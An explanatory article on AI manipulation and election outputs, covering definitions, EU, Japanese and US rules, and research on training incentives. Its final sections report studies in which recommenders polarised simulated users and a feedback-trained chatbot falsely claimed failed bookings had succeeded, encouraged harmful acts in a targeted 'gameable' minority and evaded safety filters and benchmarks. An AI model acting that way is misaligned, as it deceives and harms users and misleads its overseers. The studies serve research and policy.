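# Keeping manipulation out of AI systems' objectives, and handling election-related outputs

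## Persuasion, manipulation and election-related outputs

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are conversational programs built on language models, which are AI systems that learn to produce text from very large amounts of it. People ask them questions they once typed into a search engine, including some about elections. Prem and Kshirsagar, two Princeton University researchers who reviewed chatbot providers' election policies in October 2026, cite a Pew Research Center survey from the same year in which 42% of US adults said they use chatbots to search for information. In a 2024 survey by the Bipartisan Policy Center, 27% of voters reported asking AI tools about elections at least monthly.

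An AI system that talks with many people could manipulate their decisions. It could also mislead voters without manipulating them, by getting a polling date or a candidate's record wrong. Public bodies and AI developers have written rules that AI systems should not aim to manipulate people and should take particular care with election-related outputs. These outputs are anything a system produces about voting procedures, results, candidates or ballot measures, and any campaign material it writes. Philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised in 2026) shows, but a developer who wants to train a model against it or test for it still has to choose one.

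### Persuasion, coercion and manipulation

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is changing what someone believes or does by any method, including honest reasons, evidence and tricks. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) acknowledges this sense but reserves the word for rational persuasion, which means giving people reasons they can reflect on and evaluate. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, keeps the broad sense and treats manipulation as its harmful subset. The broad sense is more convenient for research on AI systems because an experimenter can measure a change in a user's opinion without first determining what caused it.

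Susser and colleagues explain the differences between persuasion, coercion and manipulation through the manager of a car dealership who wants her sales staff to work late in summer. She can argue that late shifts bring in more commissions because shoppers stay out later on long days, or she can offer overtime pay. Both are rational persuasion, because she acts openly and the staff can still refuse. If she threatens to fire anyone who goes home, she coerces them, because they have only one acceptable option left, though they fully understand their situation. If she makes the same threat without the authority to carry it out, she manipulates them through deception, because they decide based on a false picture of their options.

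A manipulator can use deception, which means causing false beliefs, but can also use true statements. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who tries to keep a traveller off a plane by telling him about real, recent crashes. Manipulators can also use framing. Some evidence suggests that patients accept an operation more readily when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% fatality rate. Susser and colleagues see hidden influence as the common element in manipulation. The target does not notice the influence, or could not easily notice it, and so cannot weigh it when deciding. Their companion article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence decisions covertly by targeting and exploiting people's weaknesses in decision-making.

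Susser and colleagues call manipulation a "success concept", like deceiving and unlike lying, because it has happened only if the attempt affected the target's decision. They turn to "manipulative practices", strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation, because investigators can rarely establish that an attempt had this effect. A tester can look for such strategies in a chatbot's answers without tracking down anyone who read them.

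A well-known weakness of the hidden-influence view is that nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure all look like manipulation, though the target usually sees what is going on. Susser and colleagues reply that a person who knows about the pressure has either found it irresistible, which makes it coercion, or given in to bad reasons, which makes it (bad) persuasion. This reply preserves the definition but fits chatbots poorly. A chatbot that tells a hesitating voter how ashamed her friends would be hides nothing, but it plays on her fear of disapproval and gives her no reason to prefer one candidate. A wider definition covers this case by counting as manipulation any influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's reasoning, for example through deception, hidden pressure or a known weakness. Akbulut and colleagues define it in nearly these terms. The wider definition has borderline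 cases too, such as graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, which also play on fear but which few people would call manipulative.

### How a chatbot is trained and deployed

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of human writing, including novels and other texts in which people manipulate one another, and it can learn to write manipulatively from them. The developer then trains the model further, often over many rounds, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate the model's answers, a second model learns from these judgments to predict how much a person would approve of a given answer, and the developer adjusts the first model so that its answers earn higher predicted approval. The quantity that training pushes a model to increase, often called reward, is its training objective.

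Human raters' approval is a stand-in for quality, and a model can win more approval without giving better answers. Carroll and colleagues note that language models often keep an authoritative tone even when they are wrong. They suggest this may be because the tone led raters to approve of incorrect answers.

After training, the developer or the company deploying the model can steer it with a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions placed before a conversation. A library's system prompt might tell the model to answer only questions about opening hours and loans. A classifier is a separate program, often a smaller model, that sorts text into categories. It might flag an incoming message as a voting question, so that the chatbot's page displays a link to an official site, or flag a draft reply as deceptive, so that the user never sees it. Developers build in such guardrails at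 several levels and back them with human reviewers and investigators, according to Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic plan to handle the 2026 US midterms*.

### Four dimensions of manipulation by an AI system

Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation requires a manipulator who intends the influence to stay hidden. There may be no such person behind a trained model. Carroll and colleagues set out to describe manipulation that the designer did not intend, and they sort existing definitions along four dimensions: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They do not combine the four into their own definition, because each raises difficulties.

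A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases its reward in training. For instance, a video recommender rewarded for viewing time could gain by drawing people into a long series that they keep watching only because they have already spent hours on it. Researchers look for incentives by drawing a causal diagram from the system's decisions to its reward. If a path from decision to reward runs through some feature of the user, such as their political opinions, the system has an incentive to control that feature.

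The strength of the incentive to manipulate depends on how much influence the system has over people and how far into the future training counts rewards. The time horizon matters because a recommender cannot addict a user in a single step. Even with an incentive, a model may not learn to manipulate if training is too short or the data too limited. A model can also manipulate without any incentive from its reward, by imitating text in its training data.

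Carroll and colleagues define **intent** in a technical sense: a system intends a behaviour if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This definition implies nothing about minds or moral status and takes no responsibility away from designers. One proposal they review counts an action as intended if the system performed it, the system had alternatives, and none of them promised a better result according to the system's own model of the world. The last condition is very hard to check for a language model, because nobody can simply read off its model of the world or what it is maximising.

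Systems in training sometimes try actions at random. If the definition of manipulation left out intent, it would include a single harmful, covert act of this kind. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which applies incentives, intent and covertness to European law, also uses intent to separate chance events from a systematic pattern.

**Covertness** is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is attempting to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. It is hard to say what the person must be unaware of. Hardly any users understand how a language model produces an answer, so if that were enough, everything a chatbot does would be covert. Susser and colleagues answered a similar objection about health warnings on cigarette packs. Smokers can guess roughly why the pictures are there, so the influence is not hidden even if they don't know the psychology behind it. It would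 be hidden if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to print the pictures, because people can normally assume that this has not happened. The same test applies to chatbots. Users don't need to understand the model, but they do assume that no campaign is paying for the answer, so the influence would be covert if one were secretly doing so.

**Harm** may be the worst of the four for politics, though it looks the simplest. One definition calls an action harmful if the person would have been better off without it. Applying this definition means describing how the person's views would have developed without the system and deciding whether that would have been better. People's views change anyway, often for good reasons such as reading the news. If users left alone would have drifted to the left, or become more polarised, treating that drift as the healthy baseline is a political judgement.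 Some researchers avoid the judgement by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, but that would include a program that orders mathematics exercises to help students learn more.

Akbulut and colleagues offer a more workable distinction between process harm and outcome harm. Process harm occurs whenever a system tries to subvert someone's reasoning. Outcome harm also requires that the attempt succeeds and that the change goes against the person's interests. Some legal definitions require harmful outcomes, but process harm is a much easier standard to apply to elections, because a tester can object to a trick without first deciding which vote would have been good for the voter.

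### Three ways to influence the same vote

Suppose a user writes, "I care about housing and taxes. Which candidate should I vote for?" The chatbot recommends candidate A but omits A's vote against new housing. This answer could have at least three quite different causes.

A chatbot may be built to manipulate, as when a consultant working for A sets up a "neutral voting assistant" whose system prompt tells the model to favour A without disclosing it. Researchers build systems like this to study them. Akbulut and colleagues used system prompts to give a model a covert goal, and told it to use manipulative techniques in one condition but not in another. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user. In such cases a person supplies the intent, and even the strictest of the definitions above applies.

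Training may also reward manipulation that nobody wanted. Suppose the developer trains the chatbot on users' ratings, and users give higher ratings when they leave feeling sure of their choice. An answer that omits the awkward housing vote removes a doubt and earns a better score. Nobody at the company favours A, and the chatbot might push B just as hard with another user. This is an incentive to influence, meaning that changing the user's beliefs would raise the system's score on its training objective.

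The influence may also be a side effect. The model may have been trained on far more text about A than about the other candidates, so it names A first, and that text may have rarely mentioned the old housing vote. Training did not reward the model for changing the user's mind, but she may still follow its advice.

A Dutch case shows how hard it is to tell from the outside whether a chatbot's political bias is deliberate. Before the parliamentary election of October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority tested chatbots as voting aids. In more than 56% of cases the top match was either PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA, and for one chatbot the share was over 80%, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025). Some other parties hardly ever appeared, even for voters whose positions matched theirs perfectly. The authority said the bots were not deliberately biased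 and that the shortcomings were "a consequence of the way AI chatbots operate", according to The Jakarta Post's *Don't ask AI how to vote, says Dutch watchdog* (2025). Danish researchers also found that ChatGPT and Gemini tend to favour certain parties, as the University of Copenhagen reported in *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026).

The Dutch authority's statement is evidence against a manipulative purpose. It does not establish whether the skew came from the models' training text or from what their training rewarded, and only someone with access to the whole training set-up could find out. The skew seems more likely to be a side effect, since it is not obvious why a chatbot would score better in training by sending users to those two parties. The figures cover only the chatbots' answers and do not show whether any voter acted on them.

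The remedy depends on how the problem arose. A ban on covert campaigning, enforced with classifiers and investigators, can stop a consultant who uses AI for that purpose. The ban does nothing about a chatbot that learned to make users more certain by flattering them, so the developer has to change the chatbot's objective. Skewed advice that no one planned or rewarded can be detected only by comparing answers for many different voters.

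### Four kinds of election-related request

Asking for a voting recommendation is only one way of bringing an election to a chatbot. Prem and Kshirsagar distinguish four types of request (the sample prompts are illustrations):

- **Procedures**, meaning when, where and how to vote. "I moved to another county last month. Do I have to register again, and where do I vote?" OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, lists registration, deadlines and voting locations under this heading in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026).
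- **Results**, meaning live returns and the status of a race. "Who is ahead in the governor's race, and how many votes are left to count?"
- **Candidates and ballot measures**, including what an official said. "What would Measure 4 change, and who opposes it?"
- **Campaign material**, which takes in synthetic audio and video as well as text, and also election content that governments sponsor. "Write a 200-word leaflet for my school board campaign about class sizes."

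Questions about voting procedures have right answers, but those answers vary. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from the research organisation Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), points out that rules in the United States differ from state to state, often from county to county, and can change between elections. A model trained on the last election's deadline can give the wrong date in confident terms, and someone may lose their vote as a result. On election night, results go out of date within minutes. Questions about candidates mix checkable facts with matters on which voters reasonably disagree, and requests for a recommendation fall among the latter.

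Prem and Kshirsagar identify four ways providers handle election-related outputs: they build facts from a trusted source into the answer, give neutral information, send the user to an outside source, or refuse. They compared published policies and safeguards but did not test how well these work.

With the other kinds of request, a bad answer could mislead the user, who is a voter. Campaign material could instead mislead strangers who never see the conversation, while the user knows what it is for. Most requests for it are ordinary political work, and refusing them would only hinder people such as school board candidates. A provider has to judge from the request alone whether the text is meant to inform or deceive its readers.

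## What public guidelines and laws require

Some public rules on AI apply based on a company's purpose in building a system, and others based on the system's effect on people. Only the second kind clearly covers manipulation that nobody intended.

### Japan's voluntary guidelines

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and its Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry jointly publish the *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026). Version 1.2, dated 31 March 2026, was still the latest in August, according to *日本の AI 法制* (2026), a newsletter on Japanese AI legislation from the law firm One Asia Lawyers.

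In the ministries' provisional English translation, businesses should not develop, provide or use AI "with purpose of manipulating human decision making, recognition and emotion" ("recognition" probably means cognition). They should also avoid systems that work "on the premise of unconscious control". This guidance mainly concerns purpose, so a company that sets out to manipulate people violates it whether or not it succeeds.

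In the same passage, the ministries ask businesses to handle AI outputs carefully when these bear on procedures that could significantly affect society, such as elections. A company with no political aims should still take this care. The ministries also want businesses to watch for uses of AI that feed people slanted information or narrow their options, and to take measures against automation bias, the habit of trusting an automated system too much. They suggest, for example, that staff work out their own reasons before approving an AI system's judgement.

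The guidelines address three groups. AI developers build and train systems, AI providers turn them into products and services, and AI business users use them at work. If a newspaper builds a voting guide on another company's model, the newspaper is a provider and the other company is a developer. The guidelines also cover public bodies, but not a citizen who asks a chatbot where to vote.

None of this is legally binding. The ministries call the guidelines soft law and warn only that a business may lose opportunities if society finds its efforts inadequate. Japan also passed an AI law in 2025, but it contains no penalties, and One Asia Lawyers point out that only one of its 28 articles in effect addresses companies. That could change, because the cabinet promised in a plan adopted in July 2026 to review the system continuously.

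A developer that follows the guidelines rules out manipulation as a goal and takes some extra care over elections. The passage lets the developer decide where persuasion becomes manipulation and what counts as careful handling, which could include a link to the electoral authority, a human check or a refusal to answer.

### The EU's ban on manipulative systems

The European Union's AI Act is binding law. Its Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since 2 February 2025, prohibits companies from selling, deploying or using certain manipulative AI systems in the EU. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A system falls under the ban only if it meets all of these conditions:

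- **Technique.** The system uses subliminal techniques, such as images too brief to notice, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". Honest argument does not meet this condition, however many votes it changes.
- **Objective or effect.** The technique has "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting the behaviour of a person or group. Either one is enough.
- **Impaired decision.** The distortion works by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, and it causes them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
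- **Significant harm.** The decision causes significant harm to that person, to someone else or to a group, or is reasonably likely to.

Recital 29, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, extends manipulation to techniques that people notice but cannot resist. The Act is therefore broader than the hidden-influence view of Susser and colleagues, and it could cover a chatbot that openly plays on a voter's fear of disapproval. It is also narrower than many research definitions in one respect, because it requires harm that has happened or probably will, while Akbulut and colleagues also count process harm.

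On a literal reading, the law may not cover an attempt that changed nobody's mind, because the text requires that the technique caused a decision. The word "objective", however, suggests that a failed attempt could also break the law.

### Purpose and effect in one case

Suppose a company trains a companion chatbot to keep people talking for as long as possible, and nobody there cares who wins the election. Training leads the chatbot to make alarming claims about one candidate's pension plans because those claims hold older users' attention, and some of those users end up voting against her.

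Under the Japanese wording, the company did not build the chatbot to manipulate voters. A critic could reply that tuning a product to hold people's attention through fear already manipulates their emotions, but the company would say its purpose was engagement. The ministries' request for care over elections still applies, but nothing enforces it.

Under Article 5(1)(a), a regulator does not have to show that the company wanted to change votes, because the effect is enough. Intent may still matter, though, because the Act bans "purposefully" manipulative techniques, and here no person had that purpose. In its 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, the European Commission reads the ban as covering manipulation that a system learned in training, for instance because human reviewers gave manipulative answers good ratings. The Act's definition of an AI system gives this reading some support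 because it includes systems with "explicit or implicit objectives". A regulator could argue that the chatbot's learned habit of alarming people is an implicit objective.

The harm condition is harder to apply to elections. Recital 29 lists serious effects on physical health, psychological health and financial interests "in particular". A person manipulated into voting for a different candidate has not obviously suffered any of these. The regulator could say that the manipulation harms the candidate or the electorate as a group, but it would then have to explain why a changed vote is a harm. The best answer is probably that voters lost the chance to decide on accurate information. The Act does not make clear whether that loss alone counts as significant harm.

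The two tests also require different evidence. An investigator can look for a purpose in the chatbot's system prompt, its training objective and the company's internal messages before anyone uses the product. Evidence of an effect usually comes after people have talked to the chatbot, and the secret ballot hides how they voted. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to the engagement-tuned chatbot or an ordinary one and compare their voting intentions afterwards. This would reveal an average shift among the volunteers but could not identify which real voters had changed their minds.

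A purpose test is easier to apply early and gives developers a clear rule, but it misses most of the manipulation that training can produce by accident. An effect test covers those cases, but the effects are difficult to prove. Good intentions are no defence under an effect test, so a developer has to find out how its chatbot affects users.

The Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices give little help with such a case. In *Prohibited Artificial Intelligence Practices Under the AI Act*, the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), a network of organisations that support democracy, criticises the guidelines for lacking concrete examples and a direct focus on elections. It calls for stronger enforcement and later studies of real incidents. The criticism seems fair, since the harm condition leaves so much to interpretation that a worked election example would help developers more than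 another general definition.

### AI systems intended to influence elections

The AI Act also has a separate rule on electoral influence, which applies even when the influence is honest. Point 8(b) of Annex III classifies as high-risk any AI system intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. In Recital 62, the lawmakers cite the dangers of undue outside interference with the right to vote and of damage to democracy and the rule of law.

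High-risk systems remain legal, but before putting one on the market, its provider must assess and reduce the risks, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible and meet accuracy standards. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation on 19 May, treat political influence as a legitimate activity that needs safeguards. Illegitimate interference, including covert campaigns by foreign states, falls mainly under other EU laws on political advertising and online platforms.

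The Commission sets two conditions for point 8(b). The provider must intend the system to influence an election, and people must be directly exposed to its outputs.

On intention, the Commission writes that a system must be "directed towards electoral influence, not merely be incidentally capable of it". The intended influence can be on which party people choose or whether they vote at all, and blank ballots and local elections also count. It does not matter who will use the system, and the Commission calls the actual result "immaterial". A party's persuasion chatbot is therefore high-risk even if it persuades no one. The companion chatbot that turned pensioners against a candidate would normally fall outside this category because its influence was incidental.

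Direct exposure separates systems that reach voters from tools that campaigns use behind the scenes, for instance to plan rallies or predict donations. The draft illustrates both conditions with examples:

| AI system | Classification in the draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that persuades voters to support a candidate | High-risk | It aims to change votes and talks to voters directly |
| Targeting and delivery of political adverts | High-risk | It aims to influence potential voters |
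| App that matches a voter's views to a party | High-risk | Its personal recommendations can steer the voter |
| Neutral information chatbot for an election authority | Not high-risk | It informs voters about dates and places |
| General recommender that also shows political posts | Not high-risk | Its influence on opinion is incidental |
| Generator of slogans for a party to review and send out | Not high-risk | It helps prepare material but does not distribute it |
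| Tone checker for campaign texts that people have written | Exempt | It only improves finished human work |

Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some systems that pose little risk, including the tone checker. Systems that profile individuals do not qualify, and the Commission expects this to exclude many tools for targeting adverts. A provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk category just by adding a human reviewer.

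The two entries on campaign texts are hard to reconcile. The Commission accepts that a tone checker could appear intended to influence an election, so the checker needs an exemption. A program that writes the slogans from scratch needs none, because the Commission does not consider it intended to influence the outcome. Yet a party orders slogans to win votes. Voters' lack of direct exposure to the program's output explains the result better than intention does, since the slogans go to party staff first. A language model can therefore write thousands of persuasive messages without becoming high-risk under point 8(b), provided that the party reviews and sends them itself.

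EPD's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) raises a similar concern about software that analyses voter data. The draft excludes systems that sociological agencies use to collect and present information objectively. EPD argues that the same analysis often feeds directly into microtargeting (advertising aimed at very small groups) and should count as high-risk when it does.

### When a general-purpose chatbot counts

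ChatGPT and similar products have no single intended use, so it is hard to say whether anyone intends them to influence elections. Under the draft, a general-purpose system falls outside point 8(b) if it has "sufficient safeguards" against influencing electoral processes. The Commission's examples are a chatbot that clearly replies that it cannot give voting advice and one that provides only neutral facts about procedures, institutions, parties and candidates.

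The general part of the draft comes close to requiring providers to rule out high-risk uses. According to the Commission, if a provider presents its system as useful for nearly everything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Forbidding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's advertising or examples encourage it.

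This stretches the meaning of "intended" a long way. A chatbot could count as intended to influence elections even if its developer never thought about them, because the developer failed to rule out voting advice that users were bound to request. Under the draft, a chatbot that readily matches voters with parties, as those in the Dutch authority's tests did, could fall into the same category as a dedicated voting app.

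EPD had earlier warned that requiring intention would keep almost every AI application out of the category, and it welcomes the broader reading. But it finds the rule on general-purpose chatbots somewhat buried in the draft, and it rightly wants the Commission to specify which safeguards are sufficient. Refusing outright to recommend a party clearly qualifies, and so does linking to an official website. It is less clear how to treat other answers many voters want, such as a comparison of two candidates' housing plans, where the choice and order of facts can favour one side without any recommendation.

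Until the Commission settles this, a cautious developer would describe the chatbot's intended uses consistently in its instructions, terms and advertising, and make the chatbot behave as described. Alternatively, the developer could accept the high-risk classification and meet its requirements.

The AI Omnibus, a 2026 law that amends the AI Act, postponed the start of the rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Point 8(b) of the annex will therefore not apply to the French presidential election due in spring 2027. EPD expects the Commission to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026. They will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

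### Large platforms and the most capable models

Other EU rules already apply, regardless of a company's intent. The Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, requires very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". This duty applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU once the Commission has designated them. If the companion chatbot were part of a designated service, its provider would have to treat the shift in votes as a risk. The provider could not wait for proof that votes had changed, because the duty includes foreseeable effects.

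In the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024), the section on generative AI contains the most practical instructions in any of these documents. Where a service can produce misleading AI content, the provider should:

- base election answers as far as possible on reliable sources, such as electoral authorities, and quote them accurately;
- warn users about possible errors and point them to authoritative sources;
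- test the system for election risks before release, with both its own staff and outside experts trying to make it fail, and release it in stages;
- set measures of performance, including the factual accuracy of answers about elections, and keep monitoring them;
- use classifiers and other filters against prompts that break the service's election rules;
- make AI-generated content detectable, for example with watermarks, and show the sources of text where possible.

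The Commission recommends that election measures start one to six months before an electoral period and continue for at least a month afterwards. These recommendations are not binding, but the duty to reduce risks is. The Commission qualifies the measures for generative AI with the words "to the extent this is technically feasible". It sets no minimum accuracy, so a provider whose chatbot gets one polling date in twenty wrong cannot tell from the guidelines whether that is acceptable. Providers of smaller services have no duty under these provisions, but the Commission suggests that they use the guidelines as inspiration.

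Since August 2025, developers of the most capable models have had separate duties under the AI Act. Companies can show that they comply by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and which was published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must always examine, alongside cyberattacks, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code describes this risk as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

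The code uses a third kind of test, based on capability. A signatory must consider in advance what its model would enable someone to do, including a campaign consultant or a foreign government. It must evaluate the model for this risk, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, put safeguards in place and report to the Commission's AI Office. Each company sets its own threshold for when a model is too persuasive. A company could pass this assessment and still have a chatbot that misleads voters in small ways, because the code addresses large-scale manipulation.

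### Neutrality in US federal procurement

The United States has no federal law comparable to the AI Act, but its government sets conditions on the models it buys. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which directs federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires it to be a "neutral, nonpartisan" tool, and its developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements in its outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

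The ban on encoding judgements also depends on the developer's purpose. A developer would violate it by secretly training a model to praise one party, but not by producing an unplanned skew like the one the Dutch authority found. An agency might still conclude that a model with such a skew was not neutral.

The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how federal agencies operate, issued the implementing memo, M-26-04, in December 2025. It tells agencies to write the two principles into their contracts for language models. Suppliers must provide an acceptable-use policy, documentation of the model, guidance for users and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. An agency may ask for more, including how the supplier trained and evaluated the model. Under the order, a supplier can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing material such as its system prompt or test results,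 and agencies should avoid demanding the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. If an agency ends a contract because the supplier violated the principles and failed to correct the problem, the supplier may have to pay for shutting the system down.

These conditions cover only what the government buys, so the order does not require a company to change the version it offers the public. Neither document sets a score at which a model counts as neutral. The neutrality principle's only example of ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, which gives suppliers little guidance on how their models should answer questions about tax or immigration.

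## How training can reward manipulation that nobody asked for

A company can follow a rule against building manipulative systems and still end up with one, because training often rewards a system for a person's reaction, such as a rating or a click. The system can sometimes get a better reaction by changing the person.

### How a score can reward changing the user

Suppose a company trains a chatbot on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The training runs in a loop:

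1. The chatbot answers many users. It picks its words partly at random, so similar questions get slightly different answers.
2. Users rate some of the answers. A rating depends on the quality of the answer, but also on what the user believes, how they feel and what they can check.
3. The company adjusts the model so that answers like the well-rated ones become more likely.
4. The adjusted model goes back to the users, and the loop starts again.

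The rating does not record why the user was pleased, so step 3 also reinforces answers that reassured a voter by leaving out an awkward fact.

Clicks and minutes of use have the same flaw, and a delayed score also gives the system time to change the user before the score is taken. If a company rewards a chatbot when people return the next day, the chatbot could earn more reward by making a voter anxious about the election so that they come back.

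### Recommender systems that change their users

Researchers studied this problem in recommender systems, which choose the articles or videos a person sees, before they studied it in chatbots. A news recommender rewarded for predicting clicks can learn to predict better, or it can make its users more predictable. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change that a system causes in its own input data. Such a change can be welcome, as when a collision warning makes drivers brake, but a news recommender could also drive away moderate readers, whose clicks are harder to predict.

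Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if a system behaves as though it were not there, for instance because training counts only immediate rewards. They showed that a new training method can reveal a hidden incentive even if the score stays the same. In their simplest test, a program repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lost it half a point immediately and gained it a full point in the next round. Training counted only the current round, so the program should have defected every time, and with ordinary training it nearly always did.

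They then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. With this change, the programs often cooperated. Earlier cooperation raised a program's later scores, so when the method compared scores, it tended to copy the programs that had happened to cooperate.

In a simulated news recommender, the same addition improved predictions and made users' interests change faster and further. Krueger and colleagues had built some drift into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that the training method increased it. Moving each copy between separate environments, so that it could not benefit from its own earlier influence, largely fixed the problem in the simple tests but not in the recommender.

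Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, describe a more political version. User tampering is "learnable" if a system can raise its expected reward by changing a user's opinions. A system "exploits" it if it makes a recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations could not change opinions. This definition does not depend on the designer's or the system's intent, but an investigator can apply it directly only in a simulation, where the influence on opinions can be switched off.

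Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that showed each user 30 articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. Drawing on social media research, they assumed that articles from the opposing side would strengthen users' preference for their own side. The recommender learned by trial and error which choices led to more clicks in the long run.

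With left-wing users, the system spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning what they liked. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on but which hardened their views. In the second half, it showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users and showed centrists centrist articles. It used the same strategy on partisan users who had not appeared in training.

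A much cruder method earned similar total rewards by recommending sources at random for a third of the session and then sticking with the most successful one. Polarising users was therefore hardly necessary to earn those rewards, yet repeated training runs kept producing systems that did it. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that their simulation is far simpler than a real platform, and the result depends on their assumption about polarisation.

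### A chatbot trained on simulated users' ratings

A recommender chooses among existing articles, whereas a chatbot can word every reply for the person reading it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a chatbot would learn from users' ratings. The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all the paper's settings.

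Language models simulated the users. Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied most of the ratings, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini replaced it in one setting where it was not realistic enough. Another model wrote the openings of about 128,000 conversations, each one or two exchanges long.

The researchers used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a training method that learns from single answers labelled good or bad. It suits thumbs-up data because users normally rate one answer rather than compare two. In each round, the chatbot talked with the simulated users, and the researchers then trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations. They used the updated model in the next round and stopped when the ratings no longer improved.

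| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish and leave out the dangers |
| Booking help | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | A conversation that led them to an action they then enjoyed | To play down the harms so that more users went ahead |
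| Political questions | Agreement with their opinions | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

These behaviours emerged within a few rounds and then became more extreme. In the political setting, the chatbot inferred the user's opinion from the question. It often agreed with users even before training, and training on the ratings strengthened this tendency. Williams and colleagues also saw problematic behaviour increase in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one that was more than three times the size of the Llama model.

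In these first runs, every simulated user gave ratings that rewarded bad answers. That is implausible for the therapy setting, since many people who seek help value hard truths. The researchers divided the simulated therapy users into a "gameable" group, whose background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and a group who thought for themselves. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and treat everyone else properly, which earned it good ratings from both groups. It still did this when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

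Williams and colleagues tried this split only in the therapy setting. A chatbot might single out a few voters in the same way if their messages showed they were suggestible, but the experiment did not test that.

Ordinary tests would probably have missed the problem. On public benchmarks for flattery and toxic language, the trained models often scored no worse than the original, and the difference disappeared when 2% of users were gameable. When the researchers let a model write private reasoning before it answered, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. Such reasoning is weak evidence of intent because it may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

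### Why safety data and filtering did not solve it

Williams and colleagues first tried adding examples from two public safety datasets to every round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, the chatbot in the therapy setting remained nearly as harmful. Its benchmark scores improved, however, which would have falsely reassured a developer who relied on them.

The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to grade the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried grading with a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point scale of harm, and also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from inventing successful bookings, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking instead, for example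 by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This is harder to catch than a false confirmation, which the traveller would eventually discover.

The filter failed in the booking and advice settings because much of the problematic behaviour was too subtle for the grader to catch. In the therapy and political settings, the grader recognised most of it, but the borderline answers that passed were enough to teach the chatbot the harmful behaviour. A developer who removes only blatant pandering to extreme opinions may therefore still get a chatbot that panders. The alternative is to change the objective so that it doesn't reward influence over the user.

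### Flattery and manipulation

AI researchers call a model sycophantic if it flatters people or agrees with them at the expense of accuracy. The political chatbot in this experiment was extremely sycophantic, but it did not need to change anyone's mind, because it got its ratings by agreeing with opinions users already held. The booking chatbot manipulated users by giving them false beliefs, and the advice chatbot manipulated them into actions by hiding the risks.

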